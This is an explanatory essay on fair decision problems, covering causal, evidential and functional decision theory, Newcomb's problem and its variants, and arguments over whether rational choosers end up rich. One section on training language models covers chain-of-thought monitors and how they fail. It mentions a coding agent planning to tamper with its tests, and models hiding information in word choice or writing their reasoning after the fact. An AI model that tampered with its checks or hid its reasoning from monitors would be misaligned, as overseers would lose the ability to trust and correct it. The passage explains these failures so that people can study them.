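# Fair tests for agents whose reasoning can be inspected

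## What does it mean for an environment to respond to how an agent thinks?

In decision theory, a problem is fair if it is reasonable to compare rival theories of rational choice by the payoffs their followers receive on it. Agents who do well on a fair problem do so because they decide well. Awarding a prize by coin toss treats every entrant alike, but it isn't fair in this sense because the result reveals nothing about anyone's judgement. A driving test with an extortionate fee may be unjust, but it is fair in this sense because most people who pass it can drive.

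Theorists disagree about which problems meet that standard. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that they often call one theory better than another without defining good performance. The disagreement is sharpest over problems in which another party predicts an agent's choice, or examines how the agent reaches it, and acts on the result. In this literature, an agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program.

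### Three theories of choice

The main theories in the dispute all start from expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent performs the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes maximising expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, meaning rationality in the pursuit of given ends.

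In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student must decide whether to study for an exam. She values passing after a dull week of study at 1 and failing after one at −8. She values passing after a week of fun at 5 and failing after one at −2. If she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't, then studying is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. She would be wrong to skip studying on the grounds that she will either pass or fail and the fun is a bonus in both cases, because studying raises her chance of passing.

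So the probabilities have to vary with the act. The theories part ways over which links between act and outcome should count.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects. A follower of CDT imagines performing each act, changing only what that act would cause to change. The act's value as evidence gets no weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference between evidence and causation with a coin of unknown bias. A toss that lands heads is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but doesn't cause it to.

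A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act whose performance would be the best news. She considers how likely each outcome is given that she performs the act, whether or not the act causes the outcome. EDT and CDT usually agree, because acts are usually evidence only for the things they cause. They can disagree when an act and an outcome share a common cause. Suppose a genetic lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then evidence of cancer but doesn't cause it, so the CDT follower smokes and the EDT follower, on the standard reading, abstains.

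Functional decision theory (FDT) is much younger, and its main statement is Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An agent who follows it chooses as if fixing the output of her decision procedure, the method by which she reaches her choices, wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other, and it would be odd to imagine one of them correctly displaying something else while the other stayed the same. An accurate predictor is related to the agent in much the same way, so when she imagines choosing differently, she imagines a different prediction as well. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion makes no predictions, so she smokes. Nobody has a general method for working out which facts depend on a procedure's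 output in this way, and Yudkowsky and Soares name this as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

EDT ranks acts by E[V | act = a], the expectation of V given the act, where V is the utility the agent ends up with. CDT ranks them by E[V | do(act = a)], where "do" means setting the act without changing its causes. FDT applies the "do" to the output of the agent's decision procedure instead, and ranks acts by E[V | do(output of my procedure = a)].

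### Newcomb's problem

The standard example used to separate the theories is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice, and she put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to take only that box. Her forecasts are right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. She has since left, and the agent knows all of this.

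| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let each dollar count as one unit of utility. Under EDT, the agent's own choice is strong evidence about what box B contains, and the sums are:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

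FDT gives the same two figures, but it does so because the prediction varies with the output of the agent's procedure. Followers of both theories take one box.

A follower of CDT reasons that nothing she does now can change what is in the boxes. Let p be her probability that box B is full. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of p. So she takes both boxes. The predictor has usually foreseen this and left box B empty, so she usually leaves with $1,000.

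Almost none of this requires such an accurate predictor. With these payoffs, EDT favours one-boxing as soon as her accuracy passes 50.05%, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes predictors that someone could set up today using statistical patterns in a participant's history and physical measurements. The FDT argument for one-boxing, however, depends on how the predictor works. The $990,000 figure applies only if she has modelled the agent's reasoning in some form. If she merely sorts people by age or school grades, her forecast resembles the lesion more than the second calculator, and the argument weakens or disappears. Neal thinks the mechanism matters for CDT too, because near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the participant's thoughts. He argues that a participant who cannot tell whether they are the original or the simulation has a causal reason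 to take one box, since their choice may determine whether that box is filled.

Fifty-seven years of argument have produced no consensus. One-boxers point to their winnings, and many two-boxers answer that the predictor is simply rewarding irrationality.

In a variant due to Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in box B if and only if she expects the agent to leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose the agent does see two full boxes. Followers of CDT and EDT take both, because that yields $1,001,000 for certain and taking one yields $1,000,000. One-boxing is no longer evidence that box B contains the million, since the agent can already see it there. The FDT follower takes only box B. She considers what her procedure outputs in response to two full boxes, and what the predictor would have done given each output. One-boxing has an expected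 value of $990,010, from a 99% chance of the million and a 1% chance of finding box B empty and taking the $1,000 instead. Two-boxing has an expected value of $11,000. It is strange to leave a visible $1,000 behind when the prediction has already gone her way, but followers of CDT and EDT will hardly ever see the million.

### Four things an environment can respond to

An agent's environment is everything outside the agent that helps determine what it gets. Most environments respond to the act the agent performs. A parking machine prints a ticket for anyone who puts in the coins, whatever their reasons or habits. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, usually assumes that environments work this way. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and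 colleagues (2026) point out that the assumption fails wherever users, markets or institutions form expectations about the agent and respond to those expectations.

People often act first, based on what they predict someone else will do. Someone who lends an acquaintance $50, with no way to enforce the debt, does so because she expects him to repay it. In the thought experiment known as Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a traveller from the desert only if she judges that he will pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. Newcomb's predictor also responds to an act she predicts. The payoff depends on something the agent has not yet done and, in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, may never have the chance to do.

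A third possibility is that the environment responds to the agent's whole policy, meaning the rule for what it would do in each situation it might face, including the probability of each action if it chooses at random. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). If a car picks at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other motorists don't know which it has picked, the careful days will presumably go better, because the drop in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But once careful cars are common and people know their habits, motorists cut in front of them and deny them right of way, as some already have. The journeys then get much longer and some of the safety gain is lost. The other drivers are reacting to the car's known habit of caution, not to any single manoeuvre.

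Bell and colleagues also use a version of Newcomb's problem to show that the best act and the best policy can differ. The agent one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor, who knows p but cannot foresee the individual draw, fills the box with the same probability. One-boxing then pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 10p + 5, so two-boxing looks better by 5 at every p. But the policy's overall average payoff is 5 + 5p, which is highest when the agent always one-boxes. They prove that a broad class of learning programs, which estimate the value of each act and come to favour the highest, can settle only on a policy whose acts look best given that policy. In this problem, that policy is to always two-box, which has the lowest average payoff.

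A policy also specifies what an agent would do in situations that never come up. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment that simulates the agent with all its past rewards changed to zero, then rewards the real agent only if it does what the simulated one does.

A mathematics teacher who gives marks for working responds to how pupils reach their answers. If two pupils write down the same correct answer but one of them guessed, the one who guessed gets fewer marks. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case in decision theory, in which a predictor scans an agent's brain, finds that he follows CDT and punishes him for it. They consider this unfair, and maintain that the ordinary Newcomb predictor doesn't do this because she cares only about how many boxes he will take.

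Whether a problem is like the teacher's depends on which facts about the agent ultimately determine the payoff, not on whether anyone looks inside the agent. In some versions of Newcomb's problem, including the one in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the predictor makes her forecast from a brain scan. But she uses the scan to work out the choice, so if her forecasts are accurate, two agents who would choose alike fare alike, however different their brains. The teacher could give the two pupils different marks even if they were certain to give identical answers to every question in the book.

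### Reward, reasoning and monitors

Like teachers, developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, must choose between marking answers and marking working. In the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model is good at predicting the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces a response, a scoring system gives it a number called the reward, and the algorithm changes the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The score may come from a second model trained on human rankings, a method that *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) sets out. For tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics, a simple program can compare the output with a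 reference solution. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes a common version in which the model attempts each question several times and the algorithm favours the attempts that score above the group's average.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) notes that current models generally write out a chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, mainly because it improves their performance. Each output therefore has two parts, the reasoning and the final answer. An outcome reward is a training signal that developers compute from the model's answers or acts. A reasoning reward is one they compute from the chain of thought or from the model's internal states, the numerical activity inside the network as it runs. Outcome rewards also shape the reasoning, since the training algorithm makes the whole successful output more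 likely, but two outputs with the same answer earn the same reward even if their reasoning differs.

A monitor is a person or program that reads a model's reasoning or internal states to detect misbehaviour. It is often another language model. For example, it might flag a passage in which a coding agent plans to tamper with the tests it has to pass. Monitorability is how well a monitor can do this. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) treats it as the accuracy with which a monitor can predict a chosen property of an agent's actions.

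A model's chain of thought is not a direct record of its computation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out the conditions that monitoring depends on. The model must need written reasoning to solve hard problems, and the text must be readable and reflect the computation that produced the answer. The monitor must then catch harmful behaviour in the text, and do so better than it could by watching the model's actions alone. Any of these conditions can fail. A model may settle on an answer and write a justification afterwards, or hide information in its choice of words where no ordinary reader would notice. In September 2026 OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for its model GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier ones. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind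 finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though it still describes that model's reasoning as legible and informative.

Reading a model's reasoning and rewarding it are separate decisions. A developer can use a monitor's findings to halt an action or alert staff, and keep them out of training. Or the developer can turn the findings into a reasoning reward, which penalizes some ways of thinking even when the model's actions are the same. The environment responds to the model's reasoning in both cases, but only the reward changes the procedure that produces the reasoning.

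## Does Newcomb's predictor reward irrationality?

One-boxers point to their winnings in Newcomb's problem and taunt two-boxers with the question, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Two-boxers mostly reply that the predictor pays people for choosing badly, or that she gives one-boxers a chance at the million that two-boxers never get. If either reply is right, winnings in Newcomb's problem don't show who decides well, and the problem isn't a fair test.

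### The argument from wealth

Arif Ahmed and Huw Price gave the taunt a stricter form in 2012, which Weatherson (2024) discusses in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*. With its last step spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers end up richer on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see this before choosing.
3. If everyone can see that one option does better on average than another, it is irrational to choose the worse one.
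4. So two-boxing is irrational, and CDT, which recommends it, is mistaken.

The first line follows from the description of the problem, and nobody disputes it. People disagree about the third line, which we can call the wealth principle.

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells points out that the principle can easily assume what it is supposed to prove. The average return on an option is the average among people who choose it, so it includes whatever their choice indicates about the contents of the box. EDT followers maximise this same average, so a CDT follower who accepted the principle in this sense would already have abandoned CDT.

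Wells thinks one-boxers would do better to treat the argument as an inference to the best explanation. EDT followers get richer than CDT followers, supposedly because EDT followers choose more rationally. This version doesn't assume EDT, but it fails if something else better explains the difference in wealth.

### Rewards for irrationality

Allan Gibbard and William Harper offered another explanation in 1978, writing that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards the irrational behaviour she predicts, irrational people will be rich. Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He argued that two-boxers had no millions available when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He preferred to call the riches a "pre-reward", since the predictor hands them out before anyone acts irrationally.

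Lewis asked whether one-boxers must also accept this moral. If a predictor could penalize EDT followers as Newcomb's predictor penalizes CDT followers, both sides would have to accept that wealth proves nothing. So he imagined a predictor who announces that she will leave the million only for people she expects to make the choice that is irrational under EDT, whichever choice that is. If neither choice is irrational, she leaves nothing.

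He found that no such predictor is possible. An EDT follower compares the probability of a million given one-boxing with its probability given two-boxing. Because the visible $1,000 is a thousandth of a million, she prefers one box if the first probability exceeds the second by more than 0.001. All three possibilities lead to a contradiction:

| Suppose that under EDT | The predictor leaves the million for | The first probability minus the second is then about | The supposition requires it to be |
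|---|---|---|---|
| one-boxing is irrational | expected one-boxers | 1 | below 0.001 |
| the two choices tie | nobody | 0 | exactly 0.001 |
| two-boxing is irrational | expected two-boxers | −1 | above 0.001 |

Under EDT, a choice is rational if it is good news, and the predictor makes a choice good news by promising to reward it. Some of Lewis's colleagues objected that an agent might be certain she would do the rational thing, conclude that no million was waiting for her, and rationally take both boxes. Lewis answered that someone already certain of what she will do is no longer deliberating. He regretfully called the dispute a standoff, since two-boxers can keep saying that the winnings prove nothing and one-boxers can consistently disagree.

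His result applies only to what an EDT follower expects at the moment of choice. Gibbard and Harper had also discussed an early form of the transparent version, in which followers of CDT and EDT both tend to end up poor. As Greene (2018) notes in *Success-First Decision Theories*, someone with a different theory could ask both why they aren't rich. The EDT follower would need an excuse much like the one she refuses to accept from the CDT follower.

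Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the predictor rewards irrationality, arguing that she cares only about how many boxes people will take. A person who takes one box out of superstition, or because he misheard the rules, gets the million as reliably as a convinced follower of EDT. Greene makes the same point, that the predictor gives the reward when she predicts one-boxing. If she looked for irrationality itself, the problem would be very different.

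A small change to the problem shows that the predictor rewards one-boxing rather than violations of CDT. Suppose the transparent box holds a $1,000 debt that whoever takes it must pay, and the predictor still fills the opaque box for expected one-boxers. CDT followers would now leave the transparent box alone. The predictor would foresee this and fill their opaque boxes, so they would get the million. If she wanted to reward people for violating CDT, she would have to fill the box for those she expected to take on the debt.

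Greene reads Gibbard, Harper and Lewis charitably, as claiming only that the predictor rewards a choice that happens to be irrational. This fits most of what they wrote, though Lewis at one point describes the predictor's announced policy as pre-rewarding irrationality by CDT's standard. Schwarz illustrates the policy they are accused of describing with a host who gives a dinner for decision theorists. Guests with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those with a record of endorsing EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT supporters eat better, but this is obviously no evidence for CDT. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, the host rewards people for their theory.

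So the slogan that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality is misleading, but rejecting it doesn't refute CDT. One-boxing may still be a mistake that happens to be correlated with a full box. Greene advises people who judge acts by their causal effects to accept that rational agents end up worse off in this problem and to stop trying to make that seem less bad.

### Envying the options

The better reply for a two-boxer is about opportunity. James Joyce presents it as a dialogue in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), using a version of the problem without boxes. A rich psychologist stops people on their way to the bank on Monday and offers each a $1,000 bill. The previous Friday, he paid $1,000,000 into the accounts of those he expected to refuse. Irene refuses and is rich. Rachel takes the bill, and Irene asks her why she isn't rich too.

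Rachel answers that she isn't the kind of person the psychologist expected to refuse the $1,000, so there was no million in her account. The most she could get was $1,000, and she got it. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her. Rachel can admit that she does, because people like Irene have a million in the bank before they reach the psychologist. She envies Irene's options but not her choice, because with Irene's bank balance she would have taken the bill and ended up $1,000 richer than Irene.

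Wells supports this reply with a case that involves no prediction. An observer looks at people's eyes and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for those with blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes only the opaque box, while green-eyed Green takes both. Blue becomes far richer because of his eyes, even though he gives up $1,000 a month. Now suppose Newcomb's predictor scans people's brains and fills the box for those with some neural property that one-boxers tend to have. Wells argues that this property explains the one-boxers' wealth in the same way that Blue's eyes explain his.

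One-boxers have a reason to resist the comparison. Blue knows the colour of his eyes, so his choice gives him no further evidence about what is in the box, and even an EDT follower would take both boxes in his place. In Newcomb's problem, the neural property is useful to the predictor only because it correlates with the choice. For an FDT follower, the scan may be a way of working out what her decision procedure will produce, whereas eye colour doesn't depend on what anyone's decision procedure produces.

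Both sides could accept that a comparison of people's winnings is fair only if everyone's circumstances are the same, apart from their choices and whatever those choices make a difference to. Comparing Blue with Green is unfair by this rule, because their eye colours differ and no choice affects eye colour. But the rule doesn't settle Newcomb's problem, because the two sides disagree about what a choice makes a difference to, and each side's reading assumes its own theory. If "makes a difference" means "causes", the contents of the box have to be the same for everyone in the comparison. Two-boxers then do better, both among people who walk into a room with a full box and among people who walk into a room with an empty one (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024, *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*). If a choice makes a difference to whatever it is evidence for, the contents may vary and one-boxers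 win easily.

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer called Chloe argue for a causal link between rationality and wealth. Chloe concludes that people show their rationality by how much wealth their choices create in the long run, and that the wealth they end up with is a poor guide to it. This lets two-boxers claim their own connection between rationality and wealth. A one-boxer will presumably ask why anyone who wants money should care who created it.

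Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, argues against the claim that two-boxers lack the opportunity to get rich. He starts with a kind of example that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised for debates about free will. Jones is about to vote by pressing a button marked M for McCain or O for Obama. A neurosurgeon named Black, who wants Obama to win, has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. Jones can't decide to press M unless his brain first shows a certain pattern, and if the chip detects that pattern, Black will make him choose Obama. The pattern never appears, Jones votes for Obama of his own accord, and Black does nothing. Many philosophers say that Jones nevertheless had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

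Ahmed then changes the example in stages. First, Black tampers with the voting machine instead of Jones's brain, so that both buttons record a vote for Obama whenever the chip detects the pattern. Jones can now press M, but he still has no opportunity to record a vote for McCain. Next, the machine pays out money. Pressing O always pays $1,000. If the chip detects the pattern, Black adds $1,000,000 to what either button pays. This is a Newcomb problem, with M as one-boxing and O as two-boxing. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. By the same reasoning as for the vote, he had an opportunity to press M but no opportunity to press M without getting the million, so he had an opportunity to get the million.

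A two-boxer can reply that pressing M would have paid nothing, since Black hadn't detected the pattern and hadn't added the money. Ahmed grants that Jones lacked an opportunity in this sense. But in the same sense, Jones could have voted for McCain in the original example, since Black wasn't interfering at the time. So the argument works only against people who accept the usual verdict on the vote. Someone who rejects that verdict can keep Rachel's defence, but then has to explain why lacking this narrow kind of opportunity is what excuses people. Ahmed doubts that it always does. He borrows a case from William MacAskill in which the opaque box may hold a wish that would save a million terminally ill children and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Ahmed thinks it reasonable to blame someone who takes both.

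### A game with equal opportunities

If unequal opportunity makes the comparison unfair, a two-boxer might look for a problem that gives everyone the same opportunities but in which followers of the different theories still fare differently. Wells claims to have found one in which EDT followers end up poorer.

Wells first considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. A CDT follower looks and takes both boxes. An EDT follower knows that if she looks, she too will take both, whatever she sees, and that the predictor has probably foreseen this, so she pays not to look and takes only the opaque box. With a 90% accurate predictor, she would pay up to $799,000, and at any smaller fee she still ends up richer on average than the CDT follower. But someone who looked for free and took only the opaque box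 regardless would be richer than either of them. Wells calls that behaviour insane, because it sometimes means giving up $1,000 and going home with an empty box. EDT followers would not behave that way either, even though it would make them richer.

In his main case, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Buying looks pointless, since it leaves her $3,000 worse off whatever the box contains:

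| | Cheque | Invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Take it for free | +$6,000 | −$4,000 |
| Buy it | +$3,000 | −$7,000 |

After the coin toss determines the box's contents, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy. The predictor turns a light on if the box holds the cheque and the agent will take it for free, and off if it holds the invoice and she will buy. In the other two cases, a second coin toss determines whether the light is on. The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

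Eva follows EDT. Suppose for simplicity that she thinks the predictor is infallible, and that she sees the light on. If she buys, the predictor foresaw it, and when the light is on for a buyer, the box holds the cheque. Buying is therefore guaranteed to be worth $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the cheque is only twice as likely as the invoice, so taking it is worth 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000, or about $2,667. By similar reasoning, when the light is off, buying is worth −$3,667 and taking the box for free is worth −$4,000, so she would buy whether the light is on or off.

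Before looking, she can see that always buying would lose her $2,000 on average, while paying the fee and then taking the box for free would lose only $1,000, so she pays the fee. Casey follows CDT and knows that the light can't change what is in the box. She looks, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. The coin gives them both the same chances, and Casey ends up $2,000 ahead of Eva each time. Wells concludes that Eva is poor because she decides badly.

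One objection is that Eva does worse because she can't commit herself in advance. If she could bind herself to look and then take the box for free, she would do so and match Casey. Wells replies that Casey can't bind herself either, so this inability can't explain why Eva does worse.

Ahmed answered Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). He denies that Wells has described any single decision problem in which EDT followers do worse. He finds four decision problems in the example, and EDT followers do at least as well as CDT followers in each. He also offers his own case, in which the opportunities are equal and the CDT followers end up poorer. As Weatherson summarises the main complaint, Eva and Casey aren't choosing on the same evidence when they decide whether to pay the fee, because Eva expects to buy after looking and Casey expects not to. Isaacs and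 Levinstein, who reject EDT, agree with Ahmed about this.

The arithmetic supports Ahmed. If Casey expected to buy after looking, she would pay the fee too, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $2,000. If Eva expected to take the box for free after looking, she would keep her $2,000. Weatherson objects that the original argument has the same flaw, because in Newcomb's problem the EDT follower expects a full box and the CDT follower an empty one. But the cases differ in Ahmed's favor, because the value of looking at the light depends entirely on what the agent expects to do afterwards, while what an EDT follower expects herself to do does not affect how she values one-boxing or two-boxing.

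In this case, the wealth argument counts against EDT only if we compare people who follow one theory from start to finish. If we compare individual choices among people with the same information, the options Eva chooses always have the higher average return. For example, when the light is on, buyers average $3,000 and non-buyers average $2,667.

Weatherson has a case of his own that avoids the complaint about evidence. A coin lands, and only the player sees how. She announces Up or Down, and a near-perfect predictor, who foresaw her plan for both results, then guesses how the coin landed. She scores as follows:

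| Coin and announcement | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone announces Up. After tails, an EDT follower reasons that if she announces Down, the predictor will have foreseen it and will guess correctly, giving her 44. If she announces Up, he will have foreseen that she always announces Up and will have to guess at random, giving her an average of 34. So she announces Down. But her announcements now reveal the coin, so she gets only 40 after heads and averages 42 overall. Followers of one version of CDT, which Gallow defends, announce Up both times, so the predictor can only guess, and they average (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

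Other versions of CDT differ about what to do after tails, so this isn't a victory for CDT in general, and Weatherson doesn't want one. If the prize were below 60 instead of 400, the EDT follower would end up richer, but the change would give neither her nor her rival a reason to choose differently after tails, the only point at which they disagree. He concludes that supporters of EDT cannot coherently appeal to wealth.

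### The prisoner who buys bad news

Lewis accused EDT of commending "the ostrich as rational", meaning that its followers try to avoid bad news when they should try to avoid bad events. Isaacs and Levinstein think he was right about EDT but chose the wrong evidence, because one-boxing needn't be ostrich-like. FDT followers also one-box, and they do so because of what they think depends on their decision procedure. Better evidence would be a case where EDT followers try to avoid bad news and hardly anyone else would act as they do.

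In one proposed case, John's captors have tossed a fair coin. They will torture him if it landed tails and free him if it landed heads. While he waits, he sees a coloured light in each of two rounds, and his captors erase his memory after the first. If the coin landed tails, each light is red with probability 90% and otherwise green. If it landed heads, the odds are reversed. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light will also be red. John is sure that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. He now sees a red light but doesn't know which round he is in.

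Paying can't affect the coin, but if John is someone who pays, his own rigging causes some of the red lights, so a red light is weaker evidence of tails. Isaacs and Levinstein make one of the two lights bright and the other dim, in random order, so that no two sightings are identical. This avoids a dispute about how to reason from repeated experiences. If John doesn't pay, a light of given brightness is red 90% of the time after tails and 10% of the time after heads, so red means a 90% chance of torture. If he pays, the figures rise to 94.5% and 14.5%, so red means a chance of 0.945 / (0.945 + 0.145), or about 86.7%. An EDT follower who cares much more about torture than about a dollar therefore pays, while CDT and FDT followers keep the dollar.

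The payers are tortured as often as everyone else, and they are a dollar or two poorer. They have only arranged to get bad news more often, so that each piece of it means less. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a migraine-forecasting company to send false warnings along with the real ones, so that each warning is less alarming. They argue that the taunt about riches now counts against the people who invented it.

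This is a stronger case against EDT than the coin-toss game because it has only one kind of choice and, unlike Eva, the payers aren't protecting themselves from a later mistake. It also doesn't need a predictor, because John only has to predict that he would do the same thing in the same situation. Supporters of EDT could reply that a smaller share of the payers' red-light sightings precede torture, but John has no reason to want a lower ratio of torture to red lights. A more promising reply is to amend the theory. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that EDT would probably give a different verdict if it also required a choice to remain the best one once the agent is sure of making it. They doubt that requirement for other reasons, chiefly that it sometimes rules out every option.

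### What each side has to give up

Supporters of CDT have to give up the wealth principle. They can accept that one-boxers are richer, and that everyone knows it in advance, while denying that this makes two-boxing irrational. But they must then admit that a rational person can foresee being poorer than her less rational neighbours and can reasonably wish she were more like them. They should also stop explaining the difference in wealth by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality. Rachel's explanation is better, though it will convince only those who already think a choice makes a difference solely to what it causes.

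EDT's supporters are in a more awkward position, because the wealth principle was their argument. If they use it only to compare people who make a single choice with the same information, it restates EDT and gives a CDT follower no new reason to change her mind. If they use it to compare people who follow a theory across a whole problem, it counts against EDT in the coin-toss game, in Weatherson's guessing game and in the version of Newcomb's problem where the agent sees into both boxes. They may still be right to take one box, but they need another argument for it.

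The principle suits FDT better because FDT's followers already think about what their whole procedure earns them. They get rich even when both boxes are transparent. The prisoner's case isn't a problem for them, and Weatherson's conclusion doesn't cover theories of this general kind. But they can't apply the principle to every problem, because a host like Schwarz's could arrange for the followers of any theory to be the best fed. They have to say which problems count without just choosing the ones that FDT followers win.

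## What makes a decision problem fair?

FDT's supporters need a rule that counts Newcomb's problem as a fair test of decision-making but excludes Schwarz's dinner, and the rule can't just be a list of the problems on which FDT does well. Yudkowsky (2010) proposed one in *Timeless Decision Theory*, which set out a forerunner of FDT.

The alphabetical box is plainly not a fair test. A predictor who can read thoughts puts $1,000,000 in box A if and only if she expects the agent to choose between two boxes alphabetically by label, without considering the consequences. Anyone who takes box A because they calculate that it is the better bet finds it empty. Agents who choose alphabetically reliably do better here than those who maximise expected utility, but it doesn't follow that this is a sensible way to make decisions, even though a program that could rewrite its own code would have good reason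 to make itself choose alphabetically in this case.

Yudkowsky calls a problem fair if doing worse on it than other agents reflects badly on an agent's rationality. One unlucky result doesn't count, and the agent must be able to foresee that she will do worse. But even a predictable, long-run shortfall doesn't always show irrationality. In his version of the smoking lesion problem, a gene causes both gum-chewing and deadly throat abscesses, but chewing gum gives some protection against the abscesses. Of people with the gene, 89% die if they chew gum and 99% die if they don't. Of people without the gene, 8% die if they chew gum and 11% die if they don't. A gum-chewer with the gene fares far worse than an abstainer without it, and she knows this in advance. She has still chosen well, because giving up gum would lower her chances of survival.

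In both cases, something other than people's choices explains why some of them do better. Yudkowsky therefore asks that agents who make the same decision get the same payoff, whatever procedure led them to it. He calls such problems decision-determined, and the condition fits in a short formula:

payoff = f(decision-type)

An agent's decision-type is the choice she makes, or would make, when she faces a given decision in the problem. "Takes only box B" is a decision-type in Newcomb's problem. The function f must be the same for every agent. If chance plays a part, f returns a list of possible payoffs with their probabilities. Since f does not take the agent's procedure as an input, every decision-determined problem is also algorithm-invariant, meaning that agents who choose alike get the same payoff however they reached the choice.

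When decision theorists draw up a payoff table with acts as its rows, they assume that the payoff for an act doesn't depend on how the agent chose it. Schwarz's dinner example would need a table with theories as its rows.

### Why the payoff record isn't enough

An obvious way to check whether a problem is decision-determined is to see whether people who chose alike have in fact fared alike. Yudkowsky shows why this can mislead. Suppose there are two vaccines and two genotypes, and each vaccine makes people ill for a time that may depend on their genes:

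| | Vaccine A | Vaccine B |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype GA | ill for a week | ill for a month |
| Genotype GB | ill for a week | ill for a day |

By coincidence, everyone who has ever taken vaccine B had genotype GA. The records therefore show a week's illness for everyone who took A and a month's for everyone who took B, so the outcome appears to depend only on the choice of vaccine, and A appears to be the better choice. But among people who know all the facts, taking A is sensible for someone with genotype GA and foolish for someone with genotype GB, even though both are ill for a week.

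So the condition has to apply to the mechanism, meaning all the steps that produce each agent's payoff. No step may use any fact about the agent except her decision-types. Her genes, name, age, sex and way of thinking must be irrelevant. The mechanism may still involve chance and outside events. If a predictor fills box B for one-boxers with 90% probability, some one-boxers leave with nothing, but the problem is still decision-determined because they all faced the same gamble.

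The vaccine case fails this condition only because it mixes people with two genotypes. Among people with genotype GB, f(A) is a week of illness and f(B) is a day, so someone who picks A does worse because of her own choice. Comparing people within each genotype would be fair, which suggests that unfairness often comes from who is compared with whom rather than from the choice they face.

Newcomb's problem passes this test. Its mechanism uses the agent's decision-type twice, once when the predictor decides whether to fill box B and again when the agent takes her boxes. The decision-type is what the agent ends up doing, so she can't gain by sincerely intending to take one box and then changing her mind. Yudkowsky recalls a rabbi who avoided a red light by driving through a petrol station, and who held that this was legitimate as long as he meant to buy petrol when he turned in. A good predictor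 would have known that he would drive on despite that intention.

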